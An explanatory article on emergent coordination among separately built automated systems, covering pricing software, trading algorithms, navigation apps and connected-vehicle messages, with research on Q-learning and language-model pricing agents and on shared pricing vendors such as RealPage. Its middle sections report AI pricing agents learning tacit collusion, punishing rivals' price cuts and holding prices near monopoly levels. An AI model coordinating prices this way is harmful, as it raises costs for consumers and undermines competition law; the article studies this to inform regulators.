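# Emergent coordination among separately designed automated systems that share data

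## What counts as emergent coordination, and what the systems share

In emergent coordination, several automated systems act together in a way that none of their designers specified. It can arise when systems built by different organisations read the same data and act on the same market, road network or power grid. There are examples in online pricing, securities trading and urban traffic.

Shops that sell the same product on an online marketplace can each use a repricing tool, a program that watches rivals' prices and adjusts the shop's own price in response. Musolff (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, found that firms cut their prices by about 17% when they adopted such tools, and that market prices fell by about 10%. The companies behind the tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow.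 Competitors did follow in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, and market prices there eventually rose by 11.4%. The shops do not need to communicate for this to happen. The resulting price cycles were still fairly rare in the data.

Trading programs at different firms monitor the same exchange prices. When a price drops, some programs sell, which pushes the price down further and triggers sales by programs with quite different rules, all within seconds. The result can be a flash crash, a very fast, deep fall in market prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. In the 2010 flash crash, the stock market briefly lost roughly a trillion dollars in value. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) attributes the loss partly to hard-to-predict interactions between trading algorithms.

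Navigation services can concentrate traffic even without a crisis. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues requested routes through Florence, Milan and Rome from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom for *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024). The services' routes overlapped by 76.4% on average. In simulations, traffic converged on fewer roads once a large share of drivers followed the suggested routes, and the result was much the same whether drivers used one service or several.

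### Where the definition stops

*Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) gives the usual criterion for emergence, which is that the behaviour cannot be attributed to any individual agent. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) draws the practical consequence that showing that each agent is safe does not rule out problems between them, such as a deadlock in which every agent waits for another to move.

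"Coordination" here need not be successful or intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where people do not want them to). Emergent coordination overlaps with collusion but covers more cases. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon, each reacting to the other, ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook. Each price makes sense only in light of the other, but it is hard to see what either seller stood to gain. The resetting strategies are closer to the edge of the definition because their makers hoped for a joint price rise. However, the makers could not specify a joint rise because they did not write their rivals' programs.

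Cooperation that systems were designed to carry out does not count as emergent coordination. For example, some connected cars will exchange manoeuvre coordination messages, which *Semantic and Task-Oriented V2X Communications* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and colleagues, 2026) describes as a standard way for vehicles to share and coordinate their planned trajectories. Two cars that use these messages to merge smoothly are using the standard for its intended purpose.

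A shared reaction to an outside event does not count as emergent coordination either. When a refinery closes, every fuel retailer's program may raise its price, and each would have done so even if the others had been switched off. The natural test is whether each system would have acted the same way without the others. Correlation alone cannot replace this test because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, two decisions can move together through a common cause as well as through communication.

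The navigation apps are hard to classify under this test. Cornacchia and colleagues asked for routes on future dates so that the services would rely on typical traffic rather than live conditions. The overlap therefore came from comparable methods applied to the same roads, not from the apps reacting to one another. A strict reader would call this parallel behaviour and reserve "coordination" for the live case, in which one app's advice changes the traffic data that the other apps read. There is also a case for the broader usage, because the apps jointly produce a crowded street that no designer intended.

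The last case to distinguish from emergent coordination is a secret agreement between people. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), dealt with one in 2016. According to the CMA's *Online sales of posters and frames*, the sellers Trod and GB eye agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site, from March 2011 or earlier until July 2015 or later. They used repricing software to carry out the agreement. The CMA's *Amazon Marketplace online sellers fined £160k for price-fixing* quotes an internal GB eye email with the plan to "put prices up and share the sales". Trod accepted a fine of £163,371, and GB eye, which had reported the cartel, received immunity. The two sellers' prices might look much the same if two programs had stopped undercutting each other without being told to, but the emails established that people had agreed to it.

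### What the systems share

Shared data infrastructure is a feed, platform, network or vendor database that several systems read from or write to. Its contents and who can see them vary a good deal.

Rivals and customers can both read a public feed, such as an exchange's stream of quotes or the prices on a marketplace page. A seller's program writes to the feed by changing a price. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) note in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that by 2018 the average product price on Amazon reportedly changed every ten minutes. At that pace, a rival can respond to a price cut before many customers have benefited from it.

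In hub-and-spoke coordination, rivals coordinate through a common third party instead of directly. The third party can be a vendor whose database pools information that competitors would normally keep from one another. Each client supplies its own figures, and the vendor returns benchmarks or recommended prices. Rent-setting software for landlords is a well-known example. *CMA focus on AI and competition law*, a commentary by the law firm TLT, uses the example of the AI platform run by CoStar, a data company that is a target of the CMA's hotels investigation. The commentary adds that the legal theory is old, since the CMA's predecessor penalised Umbro in 2003 for facilitating collusion between sports retailers over the price of football shirts.

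On a city platform, services share devices and surroundings as well as data. *CityGuard* (Ma, Preum and Stankovic, 2017) points out that governments, companies and individuals develop most of these services independently and may update them without notifying the others. In its example, a traffic service eases highway traffic by sending cars past a residential area near a chemical factory. The traffic service and the factory each keep their own carbon monoxide emissions within the safe limit, but the total exceeds it.

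Connected vehicles share a radio channel. V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") messages pass between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks. *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024), from the US Department of Transportation (USDOT), stresses that cars from different manufacturers need to communicate with each other. In the American system, each car broadcasts a Basic Safety Message ten times a second with its position, speed, heading and brake status. Roadside units add the state and timing of traffic signals, the layout of the intersection and hazard alerts (*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, 2026). The range is on the order of 1,000 metres, according to *Vehicle information exchange needs for mobility applications*, an older government document.

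Europe's equivalent is the Cooperative Awareness Message. For *CAMASA*, Iandolo, Savarese and colleagues (2026) collected more than 40 million of these in Modena from production cars, mostly Volkswagens. Besides position, speed and heading, the messages carried steering angle, pedal use and vehicle size. The cars sent one about every 400 milliseconds on average, though they were allowed to send one every 100. The researchers also collected 2 million messages that cars send only when something happens, which reported stationary vehicles, growing traffic jams and other dangers.

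American deployment is at an earlier stage. According to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*, test sites in Texas and Utah showed in July and August 2026 that roadside equipment could communicate with units carmakers had built into their vehicles. A site in Arizona planned its demonstration for later that year.

An awareness message gives the sender's state, with no plan or instruction, and each manufacturer's software decides how to respond. Similar decisions by many vehicles can still produce a bad result. *Know What, Know Why* (2025) describes vehicles that all slow down or stop when they receive a broadcast warning, even those whose path does not lead past the hazard, causing needless congestion over a broad area. The hazard is an outside event, but much of the congestion comes from how the vehicles share information about it.

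The systems that share data through these channels often differ in designer, algorithm, goal, speed or access to data. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets in which different language models set the prices. TomTom alone offers one route for the shortest travel time, another that weighs time against distance, and a third that weighs time against fuel. A car broadcasts several times a second, while a shop may reprice every few minutes. Some pricing programs have data only on the profit from their own last price, while others read every rival's price. These differences matter when judging whether systems are coordinating, because two copies of one program may act alike simply because they are copies.

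### Competitive price, monopoly price and tacit collusion

Whether two pricing programs are coordinating depends on how their prices compare with what they would charge if they were competing. The competitive price is the one-shot Nash price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. It can be above cost. Bichler and colleagues note that identical firms with identical products would compete the price down to cost, but that sellers of differentiated products keep some market power. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the shops would charge to maximise their joint profit.

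A demand formula common in this research makes the difference concrete. The share of customers who buy from seller *i* at price $p_i$ is

$$d_i = \frac{e^{(\alpha_i - p_i)/\mu}}{e^{\alpha_0/\mu} + \sum_j e^{(\alpha_j - p_j)/\mu}}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the quality of the product, $\alpha_0$ the appeal of buying nothing, and $\mu$ a measure of how different the products seem to customers. For two identical sellers with unit cost $c$, each with market share $d$, the competitive price is $c + \mu/(1-d)$ and the monopoly price is $c + \mu/(1-2d)$. The monopoly mark-up is larger because a single owner does not mind losing customers from one of its shops to the other.

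With a cost of 1, quality of 2, $\alpha_0 = 0$ and $\mu = 0.25$, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93, the same monopoly benchmark that *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calculates for its experiments. The collusion index is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that sellers capture, from 0 to 1. Some studies, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion* among them, calculate an index from prices instead, and the choice matters more than one might expect:

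| Price both sellers charge | Profit of each, per potential customer | Index from profits | Index from prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.35 | 0.22 | 0 | 1.94 |

At a price of 2.35, two thirds of the customers buy nothing, and the sellers earn no more than they would under competition. A profit index of zero would then make the market look healthy. *Who Leads and Who Collects* avoids this mistake by classifying overpriced markets separately from those near the competitive price. It also has a separate category for markets with prices below cost.

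The example also shows why high prices are hard to maintain. If both sellers charge 1.93 and one cuts its price to 1.66, its profit rises from 0.34 to 0.41 while its rival's falls to 0.20. Each seller therefore has reason to cut if they compete only once. When they compete repeatedly, a cut can reduce the seller's later profits, and game theory's Folk Theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including prices well above the competitive one.

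Tacit collusion means that rivals hold prices above the competitive level without agreement or communication. Bichler and colleagues quote the OECD's explanation that competitors do this "by recognizing their mutual interdependence", and they note that most jurisdictions permit it. Communication distinguishes explicit from tacit collusion, but Hammond and colleagues warn that the distinction may blur when AI agents communicate in forms unlike our own. A high price does not prove collusion of either kind. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that one firm with a superior pricing algorithm can start a rise in prices even in a competitive market.

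### One outcome, several causes

The CMA sets out how differently the same high price can come about. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a blog post of 4 March, takes four scenarios from the scholars Ezrachi and Stucke:

| Scenario | How prices rise | Position in UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Classic collusion | People agree, and software carries out, monitors and enforces the agreement | Unambiguously illegal |
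| Hub and spoke | Rivals exchange sensitive information through a common algorithm or data hub, and may let the hub recommend or set prices | Can be illegal although the exchange is indirect |
| Predictable agent | Each firm's program reacts predictably, and may follow a price leader and punish deviations | Illegal so far as it amounts to an agreement or concerted practice; the CMA may also step in through a market investigation |
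| Autonomous AI | Systems with the goal of maximising profit learn to coordinate, with no human intent to collude | No specific rule stated |

The poster sellers belong in the top row, and the resetting strategies look most like predictable agents. The CMA finds "no overall consensus" on how often algorithms collude in practice.

These scenarios concern prices only. For automated systems in general, researchers have offered four accounts of joint behaviour. The first holds that adaptive systems learn to coordinate because restraint has brought them better results and aggressive moves have brought retaliation. The second attributes joint behaviour mainly to a shared data provider that uses all its clients' data to advise each one. The third attributes it to feedback rather than strategy, with systems reacting to data that their own earlier actions have changed. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate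 Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) models drivers with routing apps who keep switching between highways as each one fills up. The fourth account, held by sceptics, is that the coordination is largely an artefact of particular algorithms and experimental settings, or is too fragile to last outside them.

The accounts imply different responses to a disturbance. Suppose one of the two shops cuts its price by hand for a day and then lets its program resume. If the programs have learned to coordinate, the rival's program should cut its price in response, and both prices should later climb back to their old level. If a vendor is holding prices up, the one-day cut should matter less than removing the vendor's access to pooled data. If only feedback is at work, prices should go wherever the two rules lead, with no particular level to return to. If the coordination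 is an artefact, a new rival or a change in demand should end it. Real markets will seldom distinguish the accounts this clearly. For example, a fixed rule that matches the lowest price would also respond to the cut, without having learned anything.

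## The view that adaptive systems learn to coordinate with one another

The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, whose four scenarios the CMA adopted, warned in 2016 and 2017 that pricing programs might learn by themselves to compete less aggressively, without the kind of agreement that competition law mostly targets. Competition authorities came to share the concern, as Werner (2025) recounts in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*.

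Ezrachi and Stucke are right only if restraint is profitable and a program can learn that it is. Game theory addresses the first condition, and simulated markets address the second.

### When holding back pays

Suppose that all sellers charge a high price and each earns $\pi^C$ per period. A seller that undercuts the others earns a larger profit $\pi^D$ for one period. The others then retaliate by going back to the competitive price for good, and everyone earns $\pi^N$ from then on. Let the discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of profit next period, so that a patient seller has a $\delta$ close to 1. Holding back forever is worth $\pi^C/(1-\delta)$. Undercutting is worth $\pi^D + \delta\pi^N/(1-\delta)$. Holding back is at least as good when

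$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^D - \pi^C}{\pi^D - \pi^N}$$

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove this condition for a market with two sellers. Both sellers have to meet it, so one impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement.

The market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* has four identical sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Each seller earns 0.201 at the monopoly price and 0.0815 at the competitive price. A seller that undercuts to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, so the condition's threshold is (0.34 − 0.201)/(0.34 − 0.0815), or about 0.54. The most profitable undercut is to about 1.61, which earns about 0.355 and raises the threshold to about 0.56. The same calculation for the two-seller market in the previous section gives roughly 0.39. Four sellers need more patience than two because the one that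 undercuts can take customers from three rivals instead of one.

A threshold of 0.56 is not demanding for a business that changes its prices often. A firm that discounts the future at 5% a year and reprices every ten minutes has a discount factor of about 0.999999 per period. Even poor detection does not change this much. Keppo and colleagues also treat the case in which a cut comes to light only with probability $\rho$, and the threshold becomes

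$$\frac{\pi^D - \pi^C}{\pi^D - \pi^C + \rho(\pi^C - \pi^N)}$$

With the four-seller figures and the best undercut, the threshold is 0.72 if rivals notice half of all cuts and 0.93 if they notice one in ten.

Retaliation can also be temporary. In the four-seller market, with a discount factor of 0.95, it takes two periods at the competitive price to cancel the gain from the best undercut.

So the incentive is easy to create. However, the condition only shows that high prices can be stable once sellers reach them. Competitive prices are also stable, and the algebra doesn't determine which of the two a pair of programs will reach.

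### How Q-learning works

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let programs find their own pricing strategies through Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method from 1989. A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of demand and treats the rival's price as another feature of its surroundings.

The *state* is the information the program has when it sets a price. In the main experiment, this was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period. The *action* is the price it charges next, chosen from a list of 15. This gives 15 × 15 = 225 states, and the program keeps a table with 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. The number in a cell, $Q(s,a)$, is the program's current estimate of the total discounted profit it will make if it charges price $a$ in state $s$ and then sets prices as well as it can.

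After each period the program observes its profit $\pi$ and the new state $s'$, and it corrects the one cell it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\lambda)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \lambda\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\lambda$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest experience. It was 0.15 in the main case.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period, and the cell for charging 1.78 again holds 6.00. The program charges 1.78, earns 0.32, and arrives in a state whose best cell holds 6.40. With $\delta = 0.95$, the bracketed term is 0.32 + 6.08 = 6.40, and the estimate rises from 6.00 to 6.06. If the program cuts its price to 1.62 instead, it earns more at once, about 0.36, but if the rival tends to retaliate, the next state may be worth only 6.10. The bracketed term is then about 6.15, and over many repetitions the cut ends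 up with the lower estimate. The program has no concept of a price war, and its table only holds lower values for prices that have led to worse states.

A program that always chose the price that looked best would learn nothing about the other prices, so it also has to *explore*. In period $t$ it picks a price at random with probability $\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$, and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. In the main case $\beta = 4 \times 10^{-6}$, so about two thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million.

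Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning finds the best policy for a single learner in a stable environment. There is no such general guarantee for two learners, because each keeps changing the other's environment, so researchers have to run the programs to see what happens.

### The 2020 duopoly experiment

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, with two identical sellers, the demand formula given earlier, a unit cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. A session ended when neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods, and nearly all sessions got there. The researchers measured the outcome with the collusion index,

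$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller at the end, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. In this market $\pi^N$ is about 0.223 and $\pi^M$ about 0.338, so sellers that average 0.320 have an index of 0.85.

That was the average in the main case. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, the index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In 28% of the main sessions, both programs ended up charging the same constant price. In 37%, they charged constant but different prices, and in the rest their prices moved in cycles, mostly between two pairs of prices.

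High prices alone would not have shown that the programs had learned to coordinate. In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak had found that Q-learning programs restricted output, which raised prices, and did so even more when they had no memory of past moves. A program without memory cannot punish a rival for its past moves, so that result looks more like a failure to learn than like collusion. Calvano and colleagues therefore wanted to know what kept the prices high.

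Once a pair of programs had settled on stable prices, the researchers forced one to undercut the other for a single period and then gave it back control. Where both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases. When the forced cut was small, both programs went on to charge even less than the forced price before they recovered. This further drop makes sense as punishment and is hard to explain as a simple drift back to stable prices.

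The patience condition can also be tested, because programs that give little weight to future profits should compete, and they mostly did. The threshold in this market is a discount factor of about 0.40. At 0.35 the index had fallen to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from rounding to the 15 available prices. The index rose slightly again at still lower discount factors, which the researchers attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning. Programs without memory also ended close to the competitive outcome. I think a regulator would find these results more persuasive than the index itself, because they tie the high prices to the incentive that should, in theory, produce them.

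The result held under several changes to the market. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, a slower decline than in most laboratory markets with human players, where tacit collusion among four sellers is very rare. It was still above 0.77 when the two products were perfect substitutes. Random entry and exit by one seller lowered the index the most, to below 0.60.

Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, also found collusion between pricing programs when sellers take turns setting prices. Taking turns may itself make coordination easier, because each price stands while the rival responds to it. The programs converged to collusive equilibria when they had few possible prices to choose from. As the number of possible prices grew, they increasingly fell into asymmetric price cycles, though prices stayed above the competitive level.

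Werner used a simpler market, with six possible prices, in which the learned strategies are easy to read. The most successful programs had learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which means keeping a price while it works and changing it when it does not. When Werner had people play the same game, pairs of programs colluded more than any pair that included a person.

The weak point of this view is how slowly the systems learn. In the 2020 experiment, learning typically took from 400,000 to several million periods, which is years even if a period lasts only a few minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, concludes that such long timescales are irrelevant to a firm's objective. Training the programs in a simulator beforehand helps only partly. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered in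 less than a tenth of the original learning time. In a later policy article, Calvano and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk but say its seriousness is still hard to assess.

### Language models that set prices

Large language models need no training period in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same two-seller market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and could write down plans and insights to use in the next period. The agents could not communicate. Their instructions were to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation, and they were not told that their competitor was a machine.

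The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In the profitability prompt, they told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the undercutting prompt, they reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices were above the competitive level of 1.47 with both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, and the average profit corresponds to an index of about 0.55. With the profitability prompt, prices were clearly higher, occasionally above the monopoly level, and profits came close to the monopoly maximum. When asked directly, agents with either prompt always answered that a lower price would sell more, so the difference did not come from a lack of this knowledge.

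The effect has also appeared in other models, but more weakly. When Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit corresponded to an index of about 0.43. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same gap between prompts, but the average price under the undercutting prompt was below the competitive level. Wording mattered at least as much in auctions. When two GPT-4 bidders competed for an item worth the same to both, each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of that value under a prompt that stressed low payments and 0.6% under one that stressed winning.

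In their plans, the agents sometimes explain holding back as a way to avoid a price war. Of more than 88,000 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were about avoiding one, and about 60% of those came from agents with the profitability prompt. The stated reason may not be the real one, so Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The plans therefore influence the price, but the effect is small.

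The evidence for punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning experiments. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on both sellers' previous prices. With the profitability prompt, a ten-cent cut by the rival is followed by a cut of about one cent in the next period, and a permanent ten-cent cut by a cut of about two cents in the long run. Retaliation that mild would not deter much. If both sellers charged 1.80 and one permanently dropped to 1.60, it would earn about 0.35 per potential customer instead of 0.33, even after the rival's response. The estimate averages over ordinary price movements, and agents may react more strongly to a large cut. However, *Who Leads and Who Collects* also found limited retaliation. After the first 30 periods, sellers run by Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only 22% and 18% of the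 time, respectively. Markets of four Claude sellers nevertheless had an average index of 0.79.

Language models set higher prices when told to value future profit more, at least when the instruction is explicit. Keppo and colleagues told pairs of DeepSeek agents which discount factor to use. At 0.95 the pairs settled at an average price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price, and at 0 they settled at 1.47. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, the average price was 1.69 with or without a vaguer instruction that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The two results are compatible because a seller with a discount factor of 0.99 also prefers earlier profit, yet is easily patient enough to collude.

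### Uncertain demand and uncertain costs

Real sellers often cannot tell why their sales have changed. When Calvano and colleagues made demand vary at random, the index fell from 0.85 to 0.80 with moderate shocks and to 0.70 with larger ones. When Fish and colleagues also made demand vary at random, prices stayed above the competitive level under both prompts.

Constant differences in unit cost do limited harm to coordination. When one Q-learning seller's unit cost was a quarter of the other's, the index was still 0.71. Costs that change over time and are visible only to the seller who bears them are a harder test. A seller whose costs have just fallen has an innocent reason to cut its price, and its rival cannot distinguish that from cheating. If the rival punishes every cut, it starts needless price wars, but if it lets cuts pass, it encourages real undercutting. Calvano and colleagues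 left this case open in 2020. The language-model experiments do not settle it, since Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues and *Who Leads and Who Collects* all hold the unit cost fixed at 1.

### What the view predicts

The experiments refine the test described earlier, in which one shop cuts its price for a day. The rival's response should cost that shop money, but the recovery in prices afterward is more informative, because programs that simply match the lowest price would keep prices low after a cut. A tool with a built-in reset would also bring prices back up, but it would do so on a schedule chosen by its maker, whether or not anyone had cut prices.

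High prices should also appear without a shared vendor, since the programs in these experiments had access only to market prices and their own results. Hiding rivals' past prices should lower prices substantially, because the programs could no longer detect and punish price cuts.

With Q-learning, prices should rise some time after rivals adopt the software. They should dip when one rival replaces its program, as they did when Calvano and colleagues changed the programs' partners. Language models need not follow this pattern. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05, and prices then fell. Those models were therefore disposed to price high before they interacted in the market.

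## The view that a shared data provider does the coordinating

Rivals can coordinate through a database that only passes on what they file. In the early 1990s, US airlines sent their fares every day to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATPCO), a clearing house that airlines owned jointly. ATPCO combined the fares and distributed them to all the airlines and to travel agents' reservation systems. A fare could carry a first ticket date and a last ticket date, which were the first and last days anyone could buy a ticket at that fare.

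In *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company*, filed in December 1992, the US Justice Department alleged that eight airlines used these dates to negotiate fares. Suppose an airline wanted to raise a fare from $200 to $240. It could file the higher fare with a first ticket date two weeks ahead without losing sales, because it was still selling tickets at $200. If its rivals filed the same increase for the same day, the new fare took effect. If one of them filed $220, the airline could revise its own fare or push the date back, and the exchange continued until they settled on a fare.

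Airlines could use last ticket dates to make threats. An airline that disliked a rival's discount on one route could cut its own fare on a route that mattered to the rival. A last ticket date marked the cut as temporary, and matching codes on the two fares showed the rival which discount had provoked the cut. Once the rival withdrew its discount, the first airline could let its own cut lapse. The dates also had an honest use, since travellers want to know when a sale ends. All the defendants had settled without a trial by 1994, and the settlements barred most uses of the dates.

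ATPCO had no pricing model, and people at the airlines read the codes and decided what to do. A pricing vendor today may hold its clients' confidential data and also tell each client what to charge. The economist Joseph Harrington, the Justice Department and the American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit that advocates antitrust enforcement, have described how this can make competing businesses act together. On this view, prices can move together because one company advises all the businesses, even if no client's own software has learned anything.

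### From private leases to recommended rents

RealPage is the largest American provider of software that sets rents for apartment buildings. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a court filing that explains a proposed settlement with RealPage, describes how the software works.

RealPage first collects data from the programs that landlords use to manage leases and rent payments. The data include rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and forecasts of occupancy. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2026), the data update every night and show the rent a tenant pays after discounts, which an advertisement would not show.

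The product called AI Revenue Management then uses three models. One estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a particular building. The other two estimate how likely a current tenant is to renew, one before the landlord approves a renewal rent and one after. The software combines these predictions with other inputs to estimate supply and demand at the building, and returns a recommended rent for each floor plan and a price for each apartment. If a building has too little history of its own, the software can use data from a similar one.

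Rules called guardrails can override the models. The department says these rules tended to push rents above what a competitive market would produce. The landlord then accepts or rejects the recommendation, or uses an auto-accept feature instead.

Pooling data and setting a common pricing rule are separate ways to weaken competition, and the department alleged both. Pooled data lets the program use a rival's leases when it advises a landlord, while a common rule can steer clients in the same direction even if the program uses no private data. The department also alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings. Any coordination that came from those conversations would not be emergent.

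Harrington (2026) explains in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* that a pricing vendor is also better placed to run a cartel than most suppliers. A manufacturer that coordinates shops through a suggested retail price cannot easily adjust that price to demand, and it has to find out whether the shops comply. A pricing vendor can change its recommendations as demand changes, sees clients' actual prices in its normal work, and can cut off a client that undercuts the others.

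### What a vendor would build

Unlike a firm that writes a pricing program for its own use, a vendor wants to profit from selling the program, so its incentives differ from those of the firms it serves. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing*, works out how this affects the prices a vendor recommends.

The model has a large number of similar firms, each with unit cost $c$. A firm that charges $p_i$ while its rivals charge $\bar P$ on average sells

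$$q_i = a - b\,p_i + d\,\bar P, \qquad b > d > 0$$

Here $a$ is the strength of demand, which has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Only the vendor's program can track $a$. A firm without the program has to charge the same price in all conditions, and if no firm has it, the competitive price is $(\mu + bc)/(2b - d)$.

Suppose a share $\theta$ of the firms subscribe, each making its own decision. The most a firm will pay is the difference between its profit as a subscriber and its profit if it stays out while the others subscribe. When the program responds to demand in the most profitable way, Harrington's equations reduce this difference to

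$$W = \frac{\sigma^2}{4(b - d\theta)} - b\,(\bar p_{\text{in}} - \bar p_{\text{out}})^2$$

where $\bar p_{\text{in}}$ is the subscribers' average price and $\bar p_{\text{out}}$ the price an outsider would choose. The first term is the value of matching prices to demand. The second is the profit a subscriber gives up by charging more, on average, than an outsider would. If the vendor recommends high prices, outsiders can undercut the subscribers, so staying out becomes more attractive and the vendor has to lower its fee. The vendor therefore does best by keeping the average price at the competitive level.

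An agreement among the subscribers changes this calculation. If they join together or not at all, no firm can stay out while the others charge high prices. The vendor then maximises the subscribers' joint profit, as a cartel manager would. With the values Harrington uses for illustration ($b = 1$, $d = 0.75$, $c = 10$, $\mu = 100$), the formulas give these average prices:

| Share of firms subscribing | All firms, no agreement | Subscribers, with agreement | Other firms, with agreement |
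|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88 | 97 | 89 |
| 50% | 88 | 113 | 94 |
| 75% | 88 | 142 | 105 |
| 100% | 88 | 205 | none left |

The cartel price rises with adoption because fewer outsiders remain to undercut it. Outsiders raise their own prices too, though by less.

Some features that look suspicious do not help to detect an agreement. In the model, the vendor makes prices respond more strongly to demand than they would if competing firms each built their own program, with or without an agreement. Subscriptions also become more valuable as more rivals subscribe, even when the average price stays at 88. A vendor may therefore be selling only good forecasts even if most of the market subscribes and its clients' prices swing together.

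### The test and its use on petrol prices

In the model, three patterns suggest an agreement: subscribers' average price rises with adoption, other firms' average price rises with adoption, and subscribers charge more than other firms. None of these patterns appears in the model without an agreement. Harrington recommends relying on the first, because other firms may be slow to adjust their prices, and comparing the two groups can mislead if low-cost firms are more likely to subscribe.

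To run the test, an investigator needs to know which firms subscribed and what they charged, and adoption has to vary over time or between local markets. The sample also has to cover both weak and strong demand. If demand stayed at 120, subscribers' prices would rise from about 100 to about 111 as adoption went from 25% to 75%, even without an agreement. The test could also miss an agreement if high-cost firms subscribe first, because subscribers' average price may then fall as lower-cost firms join.

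An investigator with access to the pricing program can test for an agreement by feeding the program different levels of demand. Higher adoption should raise the recommended price at nearly every level of demand if there is an agreement, but only when demand is above average if there isn't.

The test has had one notable application, to German petrol stations that could buy pricing software from a2i Systems. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu had to infer when stations adopted such software, because that information was confidential. Harrington reports that they found adopters charged more on average when more stations had adopted the software, which is the pattern the test is designed to detect.

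The petrol result gives reason to suspect the vendor, but it doesn't establish that the stations agreed to anything. Programs that had learned to coordinate without a vendor's help could produce the same pattern, because they too would raise prices only once rivals had adopted them. Harrington also notes that the test does not apply to a market with two sellers, since an agreement there needs both of them and adoption cannot vary. Some of the German evidence comes from two-seller markets.

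The theory is also open to question. Harrington (2020), in *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition*, found that a vendor's program harmed competition even when only one firm adopted it, and that the harm grew as more firms did. In that model, prices can rise without an agreement. Harrington's 2024 paper acknowledges that other models may not support the test. It also discloses that a defendant in litigation over hotels' use of a data company hired Harrington after the study had begun.

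### Efficiency and the freedom to say no

Vendors and their defenders reply that the software improves pricing. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that algorithmic pricing makes the information in prices more responsive and accurate. *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, in National Mortgage Professional, reports that RealPage responded to the settlement by complaining of "a great deal of misinformation" about the software and describing the private data it had used as aggregated and anonymised.

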